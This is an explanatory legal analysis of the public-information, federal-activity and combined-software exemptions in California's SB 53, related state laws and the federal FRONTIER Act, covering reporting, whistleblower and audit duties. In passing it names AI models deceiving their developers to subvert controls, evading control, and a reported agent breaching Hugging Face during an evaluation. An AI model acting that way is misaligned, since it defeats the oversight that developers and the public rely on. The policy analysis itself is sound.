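# Exemptions for public information, government activity and combined software in AI safety and liability law

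## What do the three exemptions say, and which laws contain them?

Frontier AI safety laws place planning, disclosure and reporting duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. California enacted one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow its pattern, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US Congress. All four use the term "catastrophic risk" to define the kind of disaster a developer has to plan for, with three exemptions. The public-information exemption excludes risk from model output that people can already find elsewhere. The federal-activity exemption excludes risk from lawful activity of the US government. The combined-software exemption excludes harm that a model causes together with other software when the model made no material contribution to it.

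### Whom the laws bind and what they count as catastrophic

California's statute was the template for the others. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind general-purpose chatbots are examples. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

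The statute does not cover businesses that only use or resell somebody else's model, or developers of models that needed less computing, however dangerous those models may be. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that additional legislation may then be needed.

To count as a catastrophic risk, a danger must be foreseeable and material. The harm at stake must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Building, storing, using or releasing the developer's frontier model must be something that "will materially contribute" to that harm. The harm must also arise from a single incident, so two thousand unconnected frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion.

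The incident, finally, has to involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

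This list leaves much outside "catastrophic risk" even before any exemption applies. Help given to a human wrongdoer counts only if it concerns one of the four kinds of weapon. For example, if a model coaches a criminal through an attack on a power grid and the criminal is in charge at every step, the model's help is not weapons assistance under the statute. The cyberattack item doesn't cover it either, because a human supervised the attack.

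Developers must report "critical safety incidents". In California, the term covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The second and fourth refer to catastrophic risk, so the exemptions also apply to them.

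### The text of the exemptions

SB 53 lists the exemptions directly below the definition, in section 22757.11(c)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code. Each is one or two lines long.

The public-information exemption applies to information that a model outputs if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore does not have to treat a danger as catastrophic if it comes from facts people can already look up. For example, if someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, and it repeats the warning printed on the bottle, the exemption applies because the bottle is a public source. A rival company's chatbot that gives the same answer would not count as such a source, because it also runs on a foundation model.

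SB 53 excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the Air Force uses a frontier model to select targets in a lawful military operation, the resulting deaths do not count as a catastrophic risk under the statute, however many there are. The exemption does not cover illegal federal conduct or the activity of state, local or foreign governments.

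The combined-software exemption covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, a refinery might use a chatbot to draft staff emails and a separate program to run its valves. If the valve program fails and the plant explodes, the chatbot's developer is not answerable under the statute merely because the two programs shared a network. The clause is slightly odd because the main definition already requires a material contribution, and a model can hardly "cause" a harm to which it contributed nothing of substance. Neither SB 53 nor the laws that copy it define "materially contribute". Combining a model with other software is ordinary, and SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for that purpose.

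All three clauses are part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". The statute's main duties depend on that term, so anything the definition excludes also falls outside those duties, without any further provision. The clauses are also hard to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This list does not include "catastrophic risk", so a revision of the exemptions would have to start with the legislature.

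### How the wording developed

SB 53 developed from SB 1047, a bill Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. An early version of SB 1047 centered on "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could enable certain grave harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. A developer would have had to compare the risk of those harms with and without its model and count only the difference, which specialists call marginal risk.

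Legislators dropped that comparison from the final version of the bill, which AGORA preserves as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The central term became "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes by models, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from public information, harm from a model combined with other software, and harm that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model. These exclusions did not mention the federal government. But the bill defined a "person", and therefore a developer, as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so an agency that trained its own model would have had no duties. Harm from an agency's use of a private company's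 model, however, was not excluded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but two of its exclusions returned a year later in SB 53 with different wording. SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", and SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person. A laboratory procedure in a specialist journal might have failed the older test because few ordinary people could get hold of it, and would more easily pass the newer one. SB 53 is stricter on developers in two other respects. It requires the public source to offer the information in a substantially similar form, which SB 1047 did not. It also disqualifies every foundation model as a source, whereas SB 1047 disqualified only other "covered" models, mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A small model that anyone can download would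 therefore have counted as an independent source under SB 1047, but does not under SB 53.

The combined-software clause also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, the exclusion depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm, and "other software" expressly included other models. SB 53 refers only to contribution to the harm and does not mention other models.

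Two of the three exemptions, for public information and lawful federal activity, entered SB 53 between the first vote of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which passed the bill by ten votes to none, and the version of 5 September 2025. The best evidence is the committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. According to the analysis, amendments since that vote had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and they included new exemptions for public information, loss in the value of equity and lawful federal activity. The combined-software exemption is in the 5 September text but not in the analysis's list of amendments. Because the list gives only examples, the omission does not prove that the clause was older, but it could be, since it descends from SB 1047.

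The committee's list attributes the exemptions to the opposition in general, without naming an organisation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. Any of them, or someone else, may have asked for the federal-activity exemption. The exemptions look like part of a bargain over the scope of the whole bill, because the same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

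A fall in a company's share price can easily exceed $1 billion, so without an exclusion for equity, a product failure that frightened investors might have looked like a catastrophe. The committee's summary lists this exclusion with the other three, but the enacted definition of catastrophic risk includes only those three. The federal bill deals with equity in its definition of "property".

### New York, Illinois and Congress

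New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's text, exemptions included. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported the following month in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois came next with SB 315, which uses the same definition and the same three exclusions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal and state proposals, puts the passage of the Illinois bill before a federal discussion draft that came out in early June 2026. (SB 315 should not be confused with SB 3444, a separate Illinois proposal on liability that uses the term "critical harm" with thresholds of its own.)

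That federal draft was the 269-page Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it already had the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and the rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act.

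The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) repeats California's three exemptions almost word for word in section 2(6), but the definition around them is different. Where SB 53 has "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the federal bill has "assistance that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list. Public availability is therefore both a condition of the weapons item and the basis of an exemption, but the two tests differ because only the exemption disregards foundation models as public sources. A developer could argue that help which a freely downloadable model also gives is "publicly available" and so falls outside the definition, even though the exemption itself would not apply. The bill's wording allows this reading, though it is hard to say whether the drafters intended it.

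The sponsors' summary describes the last exclusion more broadly than the bill's text does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the exclusion covers "harm to which the model did not materially contribute", which reads like a general rule of causation and doesn't mention other software.

The federal bill also classifies companies differently. It uses the same computing threshold, but a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A heavily financed laboratory with few customers could be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise these thresholds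 by regulation, but it gives the Under Secretary no similar power over the exemptions.

| Law or bill | Status and effective date | Scale of harm | Wording of the exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | Public information (accessible to "an ordinary person") and combined software; none for federal activity |
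| SB 53, California | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | All three; "substantially similar form" replaces the ordinary person |
| RAISE Act, New York | Amended March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Follows SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Passed by early June 2026 | As in SB 53 | Follows SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US Congress | Introduced July 2026; pending | As in SB 53 | All three, plus a "not publicly available" condition in the weapons item |

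### Preemption and the future of the exemptions

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the federal wording may become the only wording that applies. Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would preempt, or displace, some state laws. It would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about frontier risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause would leave in place laws of general application, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and rules on states' own purchase and use of AI systems.

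The sponsors defend preemption on grounds of uniformity. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The state laws already share a text for the three exemptions, so there is little patchwork to prevent there, but preemption would affect a state's freedom to depart from that text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the displacement of state safeguards and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted assurance that state laws would stay in place until their federal replacements were ready. The bill's text gives a basis for this worry, because section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year after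 enactment to publish their safety frameworks.

If California deleted its public-information exemption and required developers to publish assessments of dangers that arise from public material, section 9(b) of the federal bill, read literally, might not preempt the requirement. The bill describes the transparency and auditing areas by reference to "catastrophic risks", and its definition of that term excludes risk from public information. The exemption would then narrow both the federal duties and the federal preemption, leaving states free to regulate the risks that Congress had exempted. A developer would reply that California was still regulating the same framework and the same tests, which section 9(b) reserves to federal law. A state would have more difficulty keeping its own incident-reporting rules, because the bill extends that area to "safety or security incidents involving an AI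 model", a phrase that does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Both readings seem arguable, and a court would have to decide between them.

The sponsors have since shifted in the states' favour. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released a new section-by-section summary on 19 November 2026 that turns the clause into "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state that removed an exemption would have a good case that its law should stand, since a law with fewer exemptions covers more dangers.

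A state law that is stronger than the federal one on one point and weaker on another would be harder to judge. For example, SB 53 makes the theft of model weights a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the federal bill as introduced has no such requirement. California's law would be mixed in this way if the state deleted an exemption but kept that limit. Broadband Breakfast's list of open questions includes who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

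The reported change concerns section 9(b), and nothing in the reports suggests that the definition of catastrophic risk has changed, which is weak evidence that the exemptions remain. The full text of the revision had not been released as of 29 November, and the wording of section 2(6) is not settled until the text appears.

The bill is also not close to passing. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and has been pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since it was referred there on 23 July, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a floor vote in December was possible. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that state and industry representatives were still arguing over preemption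 at the start of December, when there was no comprehensive federal law. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

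## What does a developer no longer have to do when an exemption applies?

SB 53's exemptions are part of its definition of "catastrophic risk", so they relieve a developer only of duties that use that term or another term that depends on it. Some of SB 53's duties depend on it entirely, some in part and some not at all. The exemptions do not authorize any conduct or shield anyone from a lawsuit. SB 53's duties also add to those under other laws, as a clause near the end of AGORA's copy states, so a developer with no duties under SB 53 for an exempt danger may still have duties under those laws.

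### Plans, reports and public statements

The heaviest duty in SB 53 falls on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan that the statute defines as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. They need a framework whether or not an exemption applies, but it can leave out exempt dangers. A developer does not have to set a threshold at which an exempt capability becomes alarming, describe safeguards against it, ask outsiders to examine it or weigh it before a release. The developer must still cover the security of unreleased model weights, because that topic, one of the ten required, does not mention catastrophic risk.

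An exemption from SB 53 relieves a company only of planning and disclosure, because the statute sets no safety standard for models and does not forbid the release of a dangerous one. Companies covered by the statute choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

A company may voluntarily include exempt dangers in its framework, but it is unclear whether such a promise binds it. Suppose a company promises to block instructions for a weapon even when they are public, and later stops blocking them. The attorney general could seek a penalty, arguing that the company broke "its own frontier AI framework". The company could answer that the promise was not part of the framework in the statutory sense, because it did not concern a catastrophic risk.

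Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These requirements don't depend on catastrophic risk. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. Large developers can leave exempt dangers out of the internal-use summaries and, on the reading that favours developers, out of the published ones.

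SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a model's only grave danger comes from public information, the exemption makes the statement "this model poses no catastrophic risk" accurate under the statute's definition. Most readers would interpret the statement more broadly, so the attorney general might call it misleading. The ban probably doesn't cover a lie about the exempt danger that makes no claim about catastrophic risk.

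Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to missing or deficient documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework, but not to harm caused by a model. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they face no penalty under that section if they don't.

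The exemptions have much the same effect in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, finds identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before operating a frontier model in the state, and no exemption affects this duty. The office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements by rule. It might use this power to ask about exempt dangers, though developers would surely object that it cannot make rules about dangers the legislature excluded through the statute's definitions.

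### Incidents that stay reportable

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act covers the same four kinds of incident with fewer conditions, and the exemptions affect the same two kinds.

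| Event | When reportable under SB 53 | When reportable under the FRONTIER Act | Can an exemption remove the duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights | If it results in death or bodily injury | Always | No |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury | Always | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Always | Always | Yes |
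| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control that results in even one injury, whether or not the danger was exempt. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, ask the model for a poison recipe that is also in a library book, and make one person ill. The public-information exemption does not excuse the developer from reporting. The developer could still cite the book as evidence that the illness did not "result" from the theft, because the poisoner could have found the recipe there.

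The House text of the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had, during an internal evaluation, breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). If nobody was hurt, the breach would not be reportable as a loss of control under SB 53, but it might be under the federal bill. However, the federal bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI had prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, so a developer in that position could deny that it had lost control.

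### A worked example

Suppose that a large frontier developer in California is about to release a model. Its testers find that the model gives clear instructions for making and dispersing a toxic chemical, and they estimate that an attack could kill more than 50 people. A colleague then finds substantially the same instructions in a declassified manual on a public library's website. Assume that the model adds nothing to the manual, so that the whole danger falls inside the public-information exemption. Under SB 53 the company must still:

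- publish its safety framework, review it every year and follow it for dangers that are not exempt;
- publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and general restrictions;
- summarise in that report its assessments of other catastrophic risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks;
- send the state its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
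- report any theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, even if this chemical is involved;
- refrain from punishing covered employees who report a violation of these duties.

The company may release the model without filtering out the instructions or warning the state about them. If an attacker follows the instructions and kills 60 people, the company does not have to report the attack unless a theft of weights or a loss of control played a part. The authorities would know about the deaths, but not necessarily that a model had been involved.

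It is less clear whether the published summary must mention the finding. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of assessments done to find the dangers their frameworks cover, and the testers were looking for one of these, a chemical-weapons danger. On this reading, the company must publish the result and can add that it considers the danger exempt. The company would reply that the test stopped being an assessment of catastrophic risk once the manual was found. The first reading seems better because courts must construe SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, but no provision settles the point.

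If the company's reading is right, outsiders are unlikely to notice that it relied on an exemption. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. Leaving out an exempt danger is not a redaction, so these rules do not apply. A reader of the summary could not tell whether the model had failed to produce the instructions or the company had left them out because it judged them public. No official approves that judgement in advance. The attorney general could challenge it in court, but would first have to hear about it, most likely from an employee.

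### What employees may report

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in California's Labor Code, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk and its three exemptions, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over them. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's duties or that its work puts the public in specific, substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

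Suppose a tester in the example knows about the manual and reports the chemical instructions anyway. Her report does not concern a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, because the danger is exempt. If the company has followed its framework and published what it must, the report does not reveal a violation either. The chapter then does not protect her, even if she only warned her manager, because the same conditions apply to internal warnings.

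An employee who discloses an exempt danger loses several protections. A protected employee can ask a court for an injunction and legal fees. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for independent, legitimate reasons. The chapter also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but a company could still hold an employee to a confidentiality agreement about an exempt danger.

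Her position is better if she does not know about the manual, because she may then have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, even though she is wrong. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, regards this standard as friendly to whistleblowers. LawAI still worries that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries will deter people, because employees can seldom calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. The exemptions mean that employees must also judge whether the law covers that harm.

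California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of a violation of law, so LawAI points out that reporting a serious danger that breaks no law is not enough. The tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other law. According to LawAI, New York's general law protects reports of dangers to public health and safety, and harm to one person can be enough. A tester in New York might therefore be safer reporting an exempt danger than one in California, although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

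Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that AI employees in California already have significant common-law rights through wrongful discharge claims, which courts allow when a dismissal violates public policy. These claims help only employees who have lost their jobs. The company could also cite the exemption as evidence that public policy tolerates the danger the employee reported, though a court need not accept that.

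Luskin objects in particular to the federal-activity exemption. She cites atomic testing in Nevada, a lawful federal activity that killed or seriously harmed many people. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who reported a comparable danger in a federal agency's lawful use of a model.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated SB 53. But LawAI observes that if she lacks reasonable cause for that belief, she has no claim under the chapter if the company identifies and punishes her. The chapter does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

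The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, and it could also weaken California's. If Congress displaced SB 53's publication and reporting duties, employees would have fewer violations to report. The protection for employees who report danger would probably survive, because it does not require developers to publish, audit or report anything, but the exemptions limit this part of the whistleblower protection most directly.

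### Audits and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks that SB 53 lacks, and most of them depend on the same definition. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would have access to unredacted records and might well find the chemical instructions in the example. But the framework need not cover those instructions, so the auditor would have no commitment to judge them against.

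Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. An exemption removes harms from this comparison but no benefits. The bill prescribes no units, but suppose an assessor puts the expected benefit at 10, the expected harm from catastrophic risks that are not exempt at 6, and the expected harm from exempt dangers at 7. The model passes because 10 exceeds 6, although the total expected harm is 13.

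Omitting the 7 may be right for public information if the harm would be just as likely without the model. This reasoning does not apply to federal activity. A model's value to the armed forces could count as a benefit, while deaths from its use in lawful operations would not count as a catastrophic risk.

The same limit applies to the bill's strongest power. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. But the Secretary could not use this power against the chemical instructions in the example, even if an attack were hours away.

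An exemption could also end an order already in force. The Secretary must rescind an order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose an order rests only on a model's ability to reveal an unpublished method for making a weapon, and a journal then publishes the method. The developer could apply for rescission because the information is now public, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide. The public might by then be in more danger than when the Secretary issued the order.

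Exempt dangers also fall outside some provisions that favour developers and assessors. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. This limit does not apply to exempt dangers, so officials could act on them under any other power they have. One such power might come from the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that, Broadband Breakfast reports, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down after certain incidents. Verification organisations would be immune from most lawsuits over losses from catastrophic risks in models they had assessed, but not from suits over exempt dangers.

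The federal ban on false statements depends less on the definition than California's does. It covers only knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports, but it applies to every subject the reports must include. If the company in the example wrote that its general restrictions blocked instructions for weapons, and knew that they did not, it would violate the federal ban even though the danger was exempt.

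### The duty of care in SB 1047

The same kind of exclusion would have mattered more under the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in the legislature's findings, but SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If an ordinary person could reasonably have found the instructions elsewhere, the company in the example could have released its model. Otherwise it would have had to reduce the risk to a reasonable level or keep the model off the market. Under SB 53, the equivalent question affects what the company plans for and discloses, but not whether it can release the model.

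SB 1047 would have protected more people who raised concerns, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. They could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner even if the developer had broken no law. The exclusions would have limited this protection too, but the bill's internal reporting channel would also have accepted complaints that a developer had "failed to disclose known risks to employees", which is not limited to critical harm. The tester could have used that channel to report an exempt danger that the company had concealed from its staff.

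The attorney general's powers after a disaster were also much greater. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and an injunction.

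An exclusion would have blocked a suit over the developer's failure to guard against the excluded harm, but not every suit over the resulting deaths. SB 1047 separately required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down, and neither duty mentioned critical harm. For example, thieves might have stolen a poorly protected model and killed people by following instructions that were already public. The attorney general could still have sued over the poor security and sought the higher penalty, provided a court accepted that the security failure had caused the deaths.

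## Why do the laws leave out information that is already public?

California's legislature left little record of why SB 53 exempts public information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection referred only generally to opponents' concerns. The debate over the vetoed SB 1047 is better documented. The bill's supporters argued that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its model adds. Lawmakers could also cite free speech and the difficulty of applying a safety law to a model that repeats textbooks. All three reasons support some exemption, but other areas of American law give public availability much less weight.

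### What a model adds

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who try to make a certain poison from library books succeed, and that 5 in 1,000 succeed when a model helps them. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 4 in 1,000. If the model only repeats what the books say, the success rate stays at 1 in 1,000 and the marginal risk is zero. A developer that blocked those answers would not lower the success rate, because people could still use the books.

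The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to a late version of the bill, explains that the exclusion was meant to limit the bill to marginal risks and leave out "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

Earlier drafts had applied the same comparison to every kind of harm, whether or not information was involved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, objected that this excused too much. The bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that stabbed people, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. According to the analysis, Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors had meant to leave out only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the general comparison with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

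The new test was easier to apply, but it measured marginal risk less well. A public recipe for a poison may still be hard to use because it is in an obscure journal or surrounded by fifty faulty ones. A model that picks out the working recipe raises a poisoner's chances of success, although it reveals nothing new. Conversely, the exemption does not cover an unpublished recipe, even if it adds little danger because easier ones are already in print. Researchers can measure the difference a model makes directly, by comparing people who work with and without it, but the exemption does not require developers to do so.

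The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its own solution imperfect for two reasons. It thought that advanced AI would in effect receive protections that the internet has under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Websites have that protection because other people write the posts, but a model generates its own answers. The committee also worried that information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

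SB 53 partly deals with the second worry by not counting a foundation model as a public source. But if someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum and another company's model later repeats it, the statute is unclear on whether the source is the forum or the first chatbot. If the forum counts, the baseline could rise with each generation of models. In the poison example, suppose the first model's answers spread across the web and raise the success rate for people using no model to 5 in 1,000. A second model that raises the rate to 7 in 1,000 then has a marginal risk of only 2 in 1,000, although the success rate is 6 in 1,000 higher than before either model existed.

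### The dispute over the "ordinary person"

The committee's draft excluded information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", and Wiener promised to keep working on the language. The final bill limited the exclusion to public information that an ordinary person could reasonably get, and observers disagreed about what that limit meant.

Some critics feared that developers would be exposed to liability whenever a model explained technical material clearly. Most people can open a virology paper but cannot understand it, so a model that explains it in plain language might be supplying something they could not otherwise get. The critics thought such liability would be unfair. A teacher who explains biology well in online lectures is not held responsible for a viewer who later builds a weapon, and they saw no reason to hold a developer responsible when a chatbot explains it equally well.

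Defenders of the bill replied that the wording concerned access to information, not understanding of it, and that smaller models, which the bill did not cover, already made most published knowledge accessible to ordinary people. On this reading, the bill would mainly have applied to models that did new intellectual work. The defenders also thought a chatbot was more like a private tutor than a lecturer. If a tutor coached one student through a project that turned out to be a weapon, the police would want to know how much the tutor had understood.

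One critic wanted a wider exemption, at least for computer security, that would cover any information a human expert could provide. But most experts would refuse to help an attacker. A model that does not refuse gives the attacker information that would otherwise be hard to get, even if thousands of people know it.

The ordinary-person wording fits the marginal-risk argument better than SB 53's wording. A model helps an amateur more than a trained chemist, who can already find and understand the literature, and a test based on what an ordinary person can get uses the amateur as its baseline. SB 53 has no such baseline, though its requirement of a "substantially similar form" may restore some of the lost protection, depending on how strictly courts read it.

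### Free speech and the liability of publishers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict dangerous speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of revenge at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chemistry handbook does not meet this test because it advocates nothing, and a reader may not act on it for years.

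Courts have also been wary of lawsuits against publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had not written or edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the publisher.

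The hunters had relied partly on strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries even if it took every possible care. The court held that this rule applies to tangible things such as tires and insecticides, but not to the ideas in a book. It also refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of what they publish. The hunters proposed limiting strict liability to instruction books for dangerous activities, but Judge Sneed thought this line would be too hard to draw because ideas are often linked with proposals for action. He cited cases in which courts had rejected claims over a science textbook, a diet book and a guide to metalsmithing.

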